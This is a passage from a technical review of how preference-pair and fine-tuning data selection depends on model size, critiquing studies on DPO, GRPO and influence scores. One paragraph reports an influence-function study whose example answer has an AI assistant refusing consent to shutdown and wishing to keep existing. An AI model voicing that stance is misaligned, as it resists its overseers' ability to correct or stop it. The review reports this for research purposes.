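| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 1,115 | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
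| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,594 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,972 | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 0.5 |

The hardest prompts helped Tulu and Mistral less than the others did, but they still raised every model's score by at least 6 points. Adding them to the rest of the data lowered both models' scores slightly. Both models scored best when trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts. Tulu then scored 38.9%, compared with 34.4% on all the prompts and 33.5% on a random 30%. The advantage over the full data also appeared on Arena-Hard and, for Tulu, with two other reward models. Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% figure using AlpacaEval 2, so the Arena-Hard gains of 1.3 and 1.9 points are a fairer measure of the advantage.

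#### The test of capacity

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the gap may close in models with enough capacity, because it almost vanished for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But comparing that model with Tulu-3-8B-SFT doesn't test the effect of model size, since both have the same number of parameters and come from the same pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. After pretraining, Tulu had been through SFT only, while Meta had already given Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preference training.

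Answer length may explain the pattern better than ability. The gap is smaller for models that wrote longer answers before training. Starting win rate tracks the gap less well, since Mistral has a smaller gap than Tulu despite a slightly lower starting win rate. For all three models, training on easier prompts also produced longer answers than training on hard ones (an average of 2,112 characters against 1,502 for Tulu). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already wrote long answers, so it had less to gain from writing more. Length correction should remove most of this effect, but probably not all. With only three models, the ordering could also be a coincidence.

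Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts more useful by improving their chosen responses. They picked the best of 20 samples instead of 5, or took responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but neither method gave a meaningful gain over ordinary training. They infer that the problem is the model's capacity, not poor responses. Ruling out poor responses is reasonable, although a 70B model's text also differs in style from an 8B model's, which can make DPO less effective. The claim about capacity needs a test on a larger model.

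Even that test would be hard to interpret. In self-play each model generates its own responses, so an 8B and a 70B model given the same prompts would train on different preference pairs. Both models could train on the same pairs, but then at least one of them would be learning from responses it did not generate.

### Strong source models and similar ones

The clearest reversal between sizes comes from *ZEBRA* (Jung, Park and Jung, 2025), which labels pairs by which models wrote the responses, without scoring individual responses. Each of UltraFeedback's source models gets a profile of benchmark scores, and the response from the model with the higher average becomes the chosen one. An early version of the work, called KARMA, refers to the closeness of two models' profiles as their kinship.

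One of their selection rules takes responses from the highest-scoring source models. Another pairs responses from models with similar profiles, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, on the theory that similar models write responses that are harder to tell apart. After DPO, 3B models did better with the first rule, and 7B to 8B models did better with the second. The leads below are differences in average score over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

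| Family | 3B model | 7B or 8B model | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | High-scoring sources ahead by about 17 points | Similar sources ahead by about 12 | 29 |
| Qwen | High-scoring sources ahead by about 14 points | Similar sources ahead by about 6 | 20 |

If pairs from similar models are harder, the capacity hypothesis predicts this reversal. The reversal appears in two families, and changes of 20 to 29 points are far too large to come from the choice of test questions.

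They are also suspiciously large. Some of the 8B models scored below chance after training, which on a multiple-choice test usually means that a model has stopped giving answers the grader can read. In the published version, Jung and colleagues report an average of about 40% on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, mostly with four options, even when they used UltraFeedback's ordinary labels. Instruction-tuned models of this size normally get most of those questions right. The listed learning rate, 0.00005, is more than 150 times the one Xiao and colleagues used for their 7B and 8B models. That rate would be normal for LoRA but very high for training all of a model's weights with DPO. If the training damaged some models more than others, that damage may explain the reversal better than the usefulness of the pairs does.

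The two rules also probably don't differ much in difficulty. The first pairs the best available source model with the second best, so its comparisons can be close too. When Jung and colleagues asked people to judge 150 pairs from each rule, the labels matched human preferences 78.6% of the time for high-scoring sources and 76.7% for similar ones, a difference well within sampling error. The rules differ more clearly in text quality, since two similar models can both be weak. A 3B model might simply benefit more from imitating good responses.

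The published version no longer includes model size as a research question. In its main results table, the two rules average 31% and 29%. The four leads in the table above average to a similar gap, about 3 points in favour of high-scoring sources, so an average across models would hide the reversal. KARMA's result is in the predicted direction, but it needs to be repeated with models that still work after training.

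### Maths problems with checkable answers

Maths training with verifiable rewards offers an analogy in which difficulty depends mainly on whether the model can solve the problem. A program checks the answers, so few labels are wrong and a judge's preference for long answers or a particular style has no effect. There are no near-ties because each answer is either right or wrong.

With a plain right-or-wrong reward, a model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only when its group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. In groups of eight, a problem that a model solves 2% of the time produces a mixed group about 15% of the time. If a larger model solves the same problem 20% of the time, 83% of its groups are mixed, so it learns from the problem far more often. An easy problem becomes less useful once the model almost always solves it, because few groups then include a wrong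 answer.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this with maths models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The paper sorts problems by how many of eight attempts succeed. At both sizes, medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. But success rates depend on the model, so a problem that is hard for the 1.5B model may be medium for the 7B one. Choosing medium problems for each model can therefore give the larger model harder problems. This is compatible with the capacity hypothesis, but a direct test would train both models on the same fixed set of problems.

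Verifiable rewards can still give bad feedback, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model answers a geometry problem with just the number 40, which is correct, and gets the full reward. Such lucky answers matter most on hard problems, where few attempts succeed. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the only success among eight attempts gets about 2.6 times the weight of a success in a group where half succeed. If that one success was lucky, training strongly reinforces guessing. Mislabelled preference pairs do similar damage in DPO.

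The researchers also trained a model on individual problems in separate runs, using ten problems from each difficulty group. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many lowered accuracy sharply, sometimes below the model's starting level.

#### Levels 1 to 3 against the full range

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, the study in which 0.5B and 1.5B models did better when trained without the hardest MATH problems, also reports results by difficulty level. Leaving levels 4 and 5 out of training improved the 1.5B model even on those levels. It solved 29.0% of level 4 problems and 14.9% of level 5 problems when trained on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% when trained on all levels.

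Levels 1 to 3 make up only about 45% of the data, so the improvement might have come from shorter training. To check, the researchers trained the 1.5B model on a random 45% of the data. It did even worse than the model trained on all of it, which is good evidence against that explanation.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The 29.0% and 24.9% are unweighted averages over four subjects, and two-thirds of the difference comes from geometry, where the score rose from 12.0% to 23.2%, or 14 problems out of 125. If all 661 level 4 problems count equally, the scores are 33.0% and 29.7%. That 3.3-point difference is between one and two standard errors, without accounting for variation between training seeds.

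The pattern differs for the 3B model, where the two training sets tied overall. Training on the full data did better on level 1 (75.8% to 70.9%), while training on levels 1 to 3 did slightly better on level 4 (38.1% to 36.7%). Both scored about 19% on level 5. The level 4 lead came entirely from algebra, and the full data did better in the other three subjects.

The reward design may explain some of the harm at smaller sizes. Besides marking answers right or wrong, it deducts points for running out of space or writing too little, gives a large penalty when no answer can be extracted, and adds a small bonus for correct formatting. Four wrong attempts at a level 5 problem can therefore get different scores, and GRPO's scaling turns even a small difference into a full-sized update. A small model that almost never solves such problems would then learn about formatting and length from them, but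 little about maths.

Another result appears to show a reversal in the opposite direction, with only the larger models making good use of easier data, but the reversal may be a reporting error. On MATH problems with numerical answers, training on GSM8K's easier school problems beat training on MATH levels 1 to 3 by 5.2 points at 1.5B and 3.7 at 3B, but lost by 5.8 points at 0.5B. The paper's breakdown by subject contradicts the 0.5B figure. In that breakdown, the GSM8K-trained model leads in algebra at all five levels, and averaging the subjects within each level puts it ahead overall, at about 21% against 19%.

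*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* suggests that the trend probably reverses for models above 70 billion parameters, which would have the capacity to learn from the hardest problems. The largest model it tested has 3 billion parameters, and at that size the hard problems no longer did harm but did not help either.

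## Whether value lies in the data or in the model

If larger models can use harder pairs, the value of a pair depends partly on the model. In many selection methods, however, a developer scores the pairs once with a reward model or GPT-4, then treats the best-scoring ones as good training data for any model.

Several results support this approach. Lin and colleagues got better reward models from pairs with large, consistent score differences. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. In *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), a model trained on the third of UltraFeedback with the highest average response scores did at least as well as one trained on the whole dataset. None of these measures of quality depends on the model being trained.

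Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the same preference pair can benefit one model and harm another. Huang and colleagues take a middle position, because their measure of alignment potential combines a fixed external margin with the model's implicit margin. According to the review *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers increasingly treat the value of training data as dependent on the model.

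The theory of preference training is consistent with both views. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes a general framework in which a dataset's quality lies in how likely people are to prefer one response to the other, a probability that is the same for every model. But it notes that the data influence DPO only through the implicit margins, which differ between models.

### Influence scores

Influence scores estimate a pair's value from gradients, without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues start from the standard formula for a pair $d$:

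$$\text{IF}(d) = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the DPO loss on the pair $d$, and $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient over a set of validation pairs. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Training on a pair with a positive score should lower the validation loss, and training on a pair with a negative score should raise it.

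A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the two gradients. One small step of plain gradient descent on the pair, with learning rate $\eta$, lowers the validation loss by about $\eta$ times this dot product. The simplified score therefore estimates the effect of one step well, but the effect of retraining much more roughly.

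Using the identity matrix in place of the Hessian assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and a validation gradient of (1, 1). Pair A has a gradient of (10, 0) and pair B has a gradient of (0, 5). The dot products are 10 for A and 5 for B, so A looks better. With the true Hessian, A scores 0.1 and B still scores 5. Adding A would hardly move the first weight, because the loss on the other training data rises steeply when that weight changes.

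The simplified score also leaves out the effect of the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. If the approximation's errors vary with model size, they could explain part of any difference in how two models rank pairs.

For DPO, the simplified score is

$$\text{IF}(d) \approx \beta^2\, \sigma(-m_d)\, \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta g_i\Big)^{\top} \Delta g_d$$

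where $m$ is a pair's implicit margin, $\Delta g$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's, and the sum runs over the $n$ validation pairs. A score near zero can mean that the model has already learned the pair, which makes $\sigma(-m_d)$ small, or that the pair has little to do with the validation set. A large positive score belongs to a pair that the model hasn't learned and that pushes it in the same direction as the validation pairs do. A negative score belongs to a pair that pushes against them, as many mislabelled pairs would.

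### Small, medium and large influence

Zhang and colleagues tested which scores indicate useful pairs, using 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs (passes over the data). After each epoch, they split the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately.

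Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero, so the model came to prefer the wrong responses. The highest third lowered the test loss at first, but the loss later rose while the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third steadily improved both.

The average margin and the loss can rise together because the loss penalizes a wrong order much more than it rewards an extra-wide margin. If two test pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overfits when trained on the highest third, improving greatly on some pairs and getting worse on many others.

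They blame noise in the validation labels, which makes the highest scores less reliable. But noise alone can't explain why the middle third did better. If noisy scores still correlate with true ones, the pairs with the highest scores should still be the best on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

Redundancy is a more likely explanation. The highest-scoring pairs all push the model in much the same direction, so training on them alone may push it too far. The early fall in test loss also suggests that the highest-scoring third might have done well with a shorter training run.

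### Two cheaper scores

Zhang and colleagues approximate influence with two scores that need no gradients. One of them, the loss difference, is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation pairs. If the copy is one small gradient step away, this difference is proportional to the dot product. On Qwen3-0.6B, its rank correlation with influence was 0.80.

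The other score is the pair's implicit margin after a short period of DPO. On Llama-3.2-1B, it had a rank correlation of 0.66 with influence early in training, but by the fifth epoch the Pearson correlation was 0.06. This makes sense because a pair that the model has learned has a large margin but little influence.

Their selection rule trains the model for one epoch, keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores, and trains again on those pairs. Scoring 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took five minutes instead of ten hours. The approximation seems to have little effect on performance, since Pythia-410M had an average win rate of 85.6% with this rule and 85.3% with exact influence scores.

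### Gains on five models

Zhang and colleagues report their gains over full-data training as relative percentages, such as 17.9% for Pythia-410M. The table gives win rates, so gains calculated from it are in percentage points. Each win rate is an average over 1,000 UltraFeedback test prompts, the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and the 80 Vicuna-Bench questions, with every model compared against its own SFT version. The random selection and the reward-model filter keep the same share of pairs as the rule.

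| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random selection | Reward-model filter | Zhang and colleagues' rule | Rule's gain over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 72.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 85.6 | 12.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 65.5 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 77.3 | 11.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 68.4 | 66.8 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 76.6 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 86.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 62.5 | 61.5 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 6.2 |

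The rule beat training on all the pairs for every model, and the gain in the table shrinks as the models get larger. This is weak evidence that larger models need less selection.

The three Pythia models are the best test of size because they share a family, a training recipe and a judge. The gain was 1.9 points smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, mainly because a third of each average comes from Vicuna-Bench's 80 questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with SLiC, a method related to DPO that stops training on a pair once its margin is wide enough. Those gains were 8.3, 10.3 and 8.5 points, with no downward trend.

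The two 8B models gained less than the Pythia models with both methods, but they also had a different training recipe and judge. Part of Llama's shortfall comes from measuring gains as win rates. Converted to reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, Llama's gain on the two larger tests is 0.52, compared with 0.47 for Pythia-2.8B.

Qwen's smaller gain may have more to do with its starting ability. Before preference training, its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts scored 6.9 out of 10, while Llama's scored 3.5 with the same judge. Preference training on all the pairs also improved Qwen less, so selecting better pairs had less to add.

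The share of pairs kept depends on cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues tuned, and it doesn't rise steadily with model size, so it doesn't show that larger models can use more of the data either. If two scores were unrelated, cutting the top and bottom tenth of pairs on each would leave 64%, the share listed for the three largest models.

Choosing pairs by implicit margin alone, rather than training on all of them, raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 9.5, 8.2 and 5.3 points for the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest. It lowered Llama's by 1.2 points and left Qwen's unchanged. Pairs with extreme margins may therefore harm small models more, which would fit the capacity hypothesis. But margins after one epoch depend heavily on the learning rate, which was far higher for the 8B models, so the training recipe could also explain the difference between models.

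#### How much a fixed score achieves

The win rates alone don't show that data quality depends on the model, though Zhang and colleagues take their rule's success as evidence that it does. A rule that uses the model's own losses could win because it is better at finding pairs that are good for every model.

The reward-model filter shows roughly how much a fixed score can achieve. With DPO, the filter's lead over random selection was between 39% and 71% of the rule's lead. With SLiC, it was between 43% and 98%, with no consistent trend by model size. The reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. The rule also benefited from tuned cut-offs and a validation set.

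The example of a fixed score doing harm is weak. For Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores lowered the average win rate, but the win rates on the two larger tests hardly changed. Almost all of the drop came from Vicuna-Bench, where the win rate fell by 10 points, which is only a little more than one standard error on a test of 80 questions.

### Whether models select the same pairs

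As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that their rule selects different pairs for different models. The selections overlap more between two Pythia models than between models from different families.

The overlap expected by chance equals the larger of the two shares kept, which is 0.56 for the two smaller Pythia models and 0.64 for every other pair. An overlap of 0.75 between Pythia-2.8B and Llama would be less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

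Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size and share a training recipe, yet their selections agree less than those of Pythia models that differ in size by up to a factor of seven. At least in this range, changing the model family altered the selection more than changing the size did. The Pythia models' selections may agree so well because the models were all pretrained on the same text in the same order.

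*InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in SFT data. Its method compares a model's uncertainty about each example before and after a little training, and selects about a tenth of the data. Two selections of that size would overlap by only about 10% by chance, and *SPICE* (2026) found about the same overlap between its own selection and a random tenth of a dataset.

| Models compared | What differs | Overlap as a share of the smaller selection |
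|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B | Size | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Version | 46% |
| A Qwen2.5 model and a Llama model | Family, and sometimes size | 15–20% |

Doubling the size of a Qwen model changed the selection less than replacing an 8B Llama with its successor did. The cross-family overlaps are only slightly above chance. However, these figures don't include the overlap between two selections made by the same model with different random seeds. If that overlap were only 70%, the two Qwen models' selections would overlap almost as much as possible.

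#### Training on another model's selection

Low overlap matters only if a model does worse when trained on another model's selection. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but Su and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-7B on maths. It scored 25.8 after training on random data and about the same on the two Llama models' selections (26.3 and 25.7), but 27.9 on its own selection and 30.8 on Qwen2.5-14B's.

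The exact gaps are less reliable. Su and colleagues report 31.6 in their main results for what appears to be the same setup as the 27.9 result. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the margin by which the model scored higher on its own selection than on the Llama selections.

Other SFT results are mixed. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), Mistral-7B solved 39.7% of GSM8K problems after training on data selected using Qwen3-4B's gradients, and 42.7% after training on random data. This is a single run, and the gap is less than two standard errors. *H-MSAE* (2026) reports that a subset selected for Qwen3 models also helped models from other families, though by varying amounts.

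Within the Qwen2.5 family, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.82 between data subsets' results at 1.5B and at 7B. *DataFlex* (2026) compared 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models using the same data split, LoRA settings and learning rate. The best method for selecting or weighting data varied with both model size and benchmark.

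### Influential text at 810 million and 52 billion parameters

Some of the clearest evidence that size changes which data matter comes from earlier work on pretraining. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which keeps much of the curvature information that replacing it with the identity matrix would discard.

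In one example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this answer. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages shared words or short phrases with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the answer but had related themes. They included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

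If preference pairs work the same way, a small model might learn a lesson from a pair that applies mainly to similar wording, while a larger model might learn a more general one. Two pairs that teach the same principle in different words would then be more redundant for the larger model. Grosse and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied only pretrained models. They also searched only part of the pretraining text and considered only some of each model's weights. Their scores explain why a model gives a particular answer but don't measure which data make the model better.

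### Which parts of value models can share

The DPO influence formula helps show which parts of a pair's value should be the same for every model and which can't be. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of $\Delta g_d$, and therefore of the score. If the correctly labelled pair would help a model, the mislabelled version should harm it, whatever the model's size. The amount of harm can vary, but a developer who finds a wrong label can correct or drop the pair for all models.

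Exact duplicates are also redundant at every model size, because two identical pairs have identical gradients within any given model. Whether two differently worded pairs are redundant depends on how the model generalizes, and Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that generalization changes with model size.

Part of a preference pair's value must depend on what the model already does. The weight in the formula shrinks as the margin grows, so the same pair can be useful for a model that hasn't learned the preference and nearly useless for one that has.

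A correctly labelled pair can help one model and harm another. Suppose the chosen response politely declines a borderline request and the rejected one answers it carelessly. The pair could improve a model that answers everything but worsen one that already refuses too often. Two models of the same size could differ in this way because of their earlier training. Size matters here to the extent that it changes what a model already does and how it generalizes from new pairs.

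## Small models as selectors of data for larger ones

If a preference pair's value depends partly on the model, the safest way to choose data for a 70B model is to score every pair with that model. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a smaller model instead. In score transfer, a small proxy model scores each example, and those scores determine which examples the large target model trains on. Another approach is to train small models on whole candidate datasets and compare the results, which doesn't involve scoring individual examples.

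### What has to carry over

Score transfer works only if the same ranking of examples and the same cutoff suit both models.

Suppose a 3B and a 14B model rank 10,000 preference pairs from easy to hard in exactly the same order. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with sorted data, the best fraction to keep was about 64% at 3B and 81% at 14B. Using the 3B cut-off for the 14B model would therefore keep 6,400 pairs instead of 8,100, discarding 1,700 that the larger model could use, even though the rankings are identical. The loss in performance depends on how much the larger model's score rises between those two points, which may be very little if its curve is flat near the peak.

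A developer can avoid this by taking only the ranking from the small model and training the target on several fractions of the ranked pairs. Trying 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% uses as much compute as four full runs. This search takes the same compute whichever model ranked the pairs, so a small scorer saves compute only on the ranking. Changing the cut-off also can't fix a ranking that is wrong for the target.

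Testing score transfer takes at least three training runs on the target, with equally large subsets chosen at random, by the proxy and by the target itself. If $V$ is the target's score after each run, then

$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{V(\text{proxy's choice}) - V(\text{random})}{V(\text{target's own choice}) - V(\text{random})}$$

A value of 1 means the small model chooses data as well as the target model does, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Without a run on randomly selected data for comparison, a poor selector can look good because almost any subset of that size would have worked.

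### A 3B model's order for a 7B model

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test on preference pairs, training a 7B model on pairs sorted by validation loss from 3B reference models. The 7B model gained moderately from this order, but slightly less than from its own. They conclude that small models can help, but that selection works better when tailored to the target model.

This fits their finding that models of different sizes learn pairs in similar orders. However, 3B and 7B are close in size, and the small shortfall may be due to noise. Training on data selected with a second ranking from the same 7B model, made with different random splits of the data, would show how large a shortfall to expect from noise alone.

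The test also says little about the cut-off, which mattered more than the order in their main experiment.

### A 3B model that checks labels

Small scorers seem to work well when the score measures a property of the pair, such as whether its label is sound. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, using UltraFeedback's four ratings, which include helpfulness and honesty. They labelled each pair on just one aspect, chosen at random, so some labels favour a response that is better on that aspect but worse overall.

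They trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model to predict all four aspects, using 30% of the data. For a pair $z$ labelled on aspect $k$, the model estimates the chosen response's lead $\Delta r_{k'}$ on each of the other three, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The pair's score, called its preference divergence, is

$$\text{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \neq k} \Delta r_{k'}(z)$$

If the chosen response leads by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 on the other aspects, the score is −1.9, and the label probably reflects overall quality. If it trails by 0.4 and 0.3 and leads by 0.1, the score is 0.6, and the label is suspect. The method keeps the 30% of pairs with the most negative scores. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO.

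| Target | All pairs | Random 30% | 30% chosen with GPT-4's ratings | 30% chosen by the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 22.2 |

The Llama scorer helped the Qwen model about as much as the Llama model, with gains of 6.2 and 6.5 points over random selection. It also did at least as well as GPT-4's ratings, perhaps because the ratings take only a few values and can't separate many of the pairs.

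Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried scorers of other sizes and families, and the results changed little. They think this is because each aspect is a simple pattern to learn. A 3B scorer did somewhat better than a 1B one. They didn't try the 8B target model as its own scorer, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the selection is with a small scorer.

The researchers trained their scorer, a reward model, with a penalty to offset length bias. Without the penalty, Qwen's raw win rate fell from 13.8% to 11.7%.

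These results don't conflict with the capacity hypothesis, because preference divergence finds doubtful labels and doesn't measure whether a pair with a sound label is too hard for the target model.

### Labelling a pair and judging its usefulness

A small model may correctly identify the better response in a preference pair without being able to predict whether the pair is useful for training a 70B model. A pair's usefulness depends on how training on it would change a particular model, and the 70B model may have already learned what the pair demonstrates.

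In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) mainly study labelling. They trained Qwen2.5 reward models of four sizes on human-labelled pairs and tested them on other pairs. The models agreed with the human labels 62.5% of the time at 0.5B, 63.9% at 1.5B, 64.5% at 3B and 65.7% at 7B, averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries of Reddit posts.

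A 14-fold increase in size therefore raised agreement with the human labels by only 3.2 points. Afzali and colleagues suggest that choosing between two responses is a fairly simple task. Noise in the human labels also hides some of the improvement. Suppose those labels are right 75% of the time and the model's errors are unrelated to the human ones. If the model is right with probability $a$, its agreement with the labels is $0.75a + 0.25(1-a)$. Agreement of 62.5% then implies a true accuracy of 75%, and 65.7% implies about 81%, so the true gain from size would be twice the measured one.

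#### Confidence as a selection score

Afzali and colleagues also used the 0.5B model to select data for a 7B model. The small model labelled each pair, and they took the absolute gap between its two scores as its confidence. They then measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained 7B model's answer higher than the SFT version's. Averaged over the helpful, harmless and combined HH-RLHF data, the rate was 66.9% after training on the most confident 30% of pairs, 60.8% with all of the small model's labels and 60.4% with human labels.

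So a 0.5B model's scores appear to help a model 14 times its size. But the experiment combines the effects of labelling and selection, because the small model's labels are probably more accurate on the pairs it is confident about. Training on the same 30% with human labels would separate the two effects. The experiment also didn't compare this subset with a random 30% or with one selected using the 7B model's own confidence.

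The results come from single runs and are not very consistent. Afzali and colleagues report 61.8% in one comparison and 71.1% in another for what appears to be the same setup, a 7B model trained on the human labels of the combined data. That difference is larger than the gain from selection.

Label accuracy was also a poor guide to how useful the data were. An earlier method's 0.5B annotator agreed with the human labels on the combined data only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Yet a 7B model trained on the annotator's labels scored 72.0%, compared with 71.1% for one trained on human labels. This may be partly because each model is compared with its own SFT version, which was trained on the responses the same labels marked as chosen.

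#### Weights instead of a cut-off

Their full method keeps every pair and weights its loss by the small model's confidence. For a score gap of $d$, the weight is $2\sigma(d) - 1$, which is 0 for a tie, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.91 for a gap of 3. This removes the need to transfer a cut-off from one model to another.

The method's benefit shrank as the Qwen targets grew. On the combined HH-RLHF data, its lead over human labels was 9.9 points at 1.5B, 7.3 at 3B, 4.1 at 7B and 1.8 at 14B. The summarization data showed a similar decline. Compression of high scores can't explain the decline, because the lead on HH-RLHF also falls from 0.41 to 0.11 when converted to reward with the Bradley-Terry formula.

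A 0.5B model's confidence may be a poorer guide to which data help a much larger model, or noisy labels may harm larger models less. Repeating the experiment with a 7B annotator would help decide between these explanations. The pattern may also be specific to Qwen, since with the older OPT models the lead on the same data was −1.6 points at 1.3B, 11.5 at 6.7B and 4.4 at 13B.

### Instruction tuning with 70B targets

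Tests on target models with 70 billion parameters or more have used instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and example responses). They show whether small models can score data for much larger ones, but not whether this works for preference pairs.

*SPICE* selects data using gradients from a small model. It adds examples one at a time, favouring those whose gradients add new directions to those already covered. It penalises examples whose gradients point against the average gradient of those already chosen. The table shows the average score on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), GSM8K and HumanEval (a test of programming) after training on the selected 10% of a 97,500-example dataset.

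| Target | Qwen2-0.5B selector | Qwen2-7B selector | LLaMA2-7B selector | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 51.1 |

For the 72B model, the 0.5B selector did almost exactly as well as the 7B one. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a single problem changes the average by 0.2 points, and the whole spread in the 72B row is equivalent to three problems. The scores are too close to tell good selectors from bad ones at that size. Without a random 10% for comparison, we also can't tell whether selection helped.

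Selectors from the other family did worse for three of the four targets. Qwen2-7B did 1.1 points worse with scores from a LLaMA model of the same size than with its own, and 0.2 points worse with scores from a 0.5B Qwen model. The exception was LLaMA2-70B, which did better with the Qwen selectors, by less than three HumanEval problems.

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) found a clearer failure across model families. Data selected with a Qwen model gave Llama-3.2-3B no advantage over a stratified baseline. When the researchers kept the Qwen-based mixture of data types but re-scored the individual examples with Llama, the selection beat the baseline (p = 0.007). The mixture may therefore transfer better than the scores of individual examples. The researchers also trained Qwen2-72B on a selection made for Qwen3-8B, but they did not compare it with another selection method.

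### Probing the target itself

*Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the target model should be used to select its own training data. Despite its name, the method selects SFT data, for models that read images as well as text. The name comes from the DPO-style loss it applies to pairs of training examples, where the "chosen" example is the one the target learns from more quickly.

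The method measures the target model's loss on a batch of 1,024 examples, updates the model once on that batch, measures the loss again and then discards the update. Examples whose loss fell by a larger proportion rank higher. After 16 such rounds on a small part of the data, a small network learns to predict the ranking for the rest. The final score adds a quality rating from another model and a bonus for differing from the examples already selected.

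Sun and colleagues tested whether a stand-in could replace the target model by probing a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on a random 5% of the data. The original model did worse when trained on the copy's selections than on its own, especially when the selections were small. The copy was the same size as the target, so this tests the effect of light fine-tuning, not size, but it does show that the signal is fragile. Perhaps the copy had already learned the answer format, which changed the examples it could still learn from quickly.

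The target's own signal is also a poor basis for selecting data when used alone. Training on the 10% of the data it selected gave 92.3% of the performance of full-data training, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%. Selecting by quality and diversity gave 100.2%, and adding the target's signal raised this to 102.6%. Adding the copy's signal instead lowered it to 97.8%, so using neither model's signal was better than using the copy's.

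Sun and colleagues also probed and trained a 13B version of LLaVA. Their method again beat random selection, but with 5%, 10% or 15% of the data it reached only about 94% of full-data performance. At 7B, the selected subsets had matched or beaten the full dataset. A share of the data that is enough for a smaller model may therefore be too small for a larger one, even when the larger model scores the data itself.

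### How much of the gain survives

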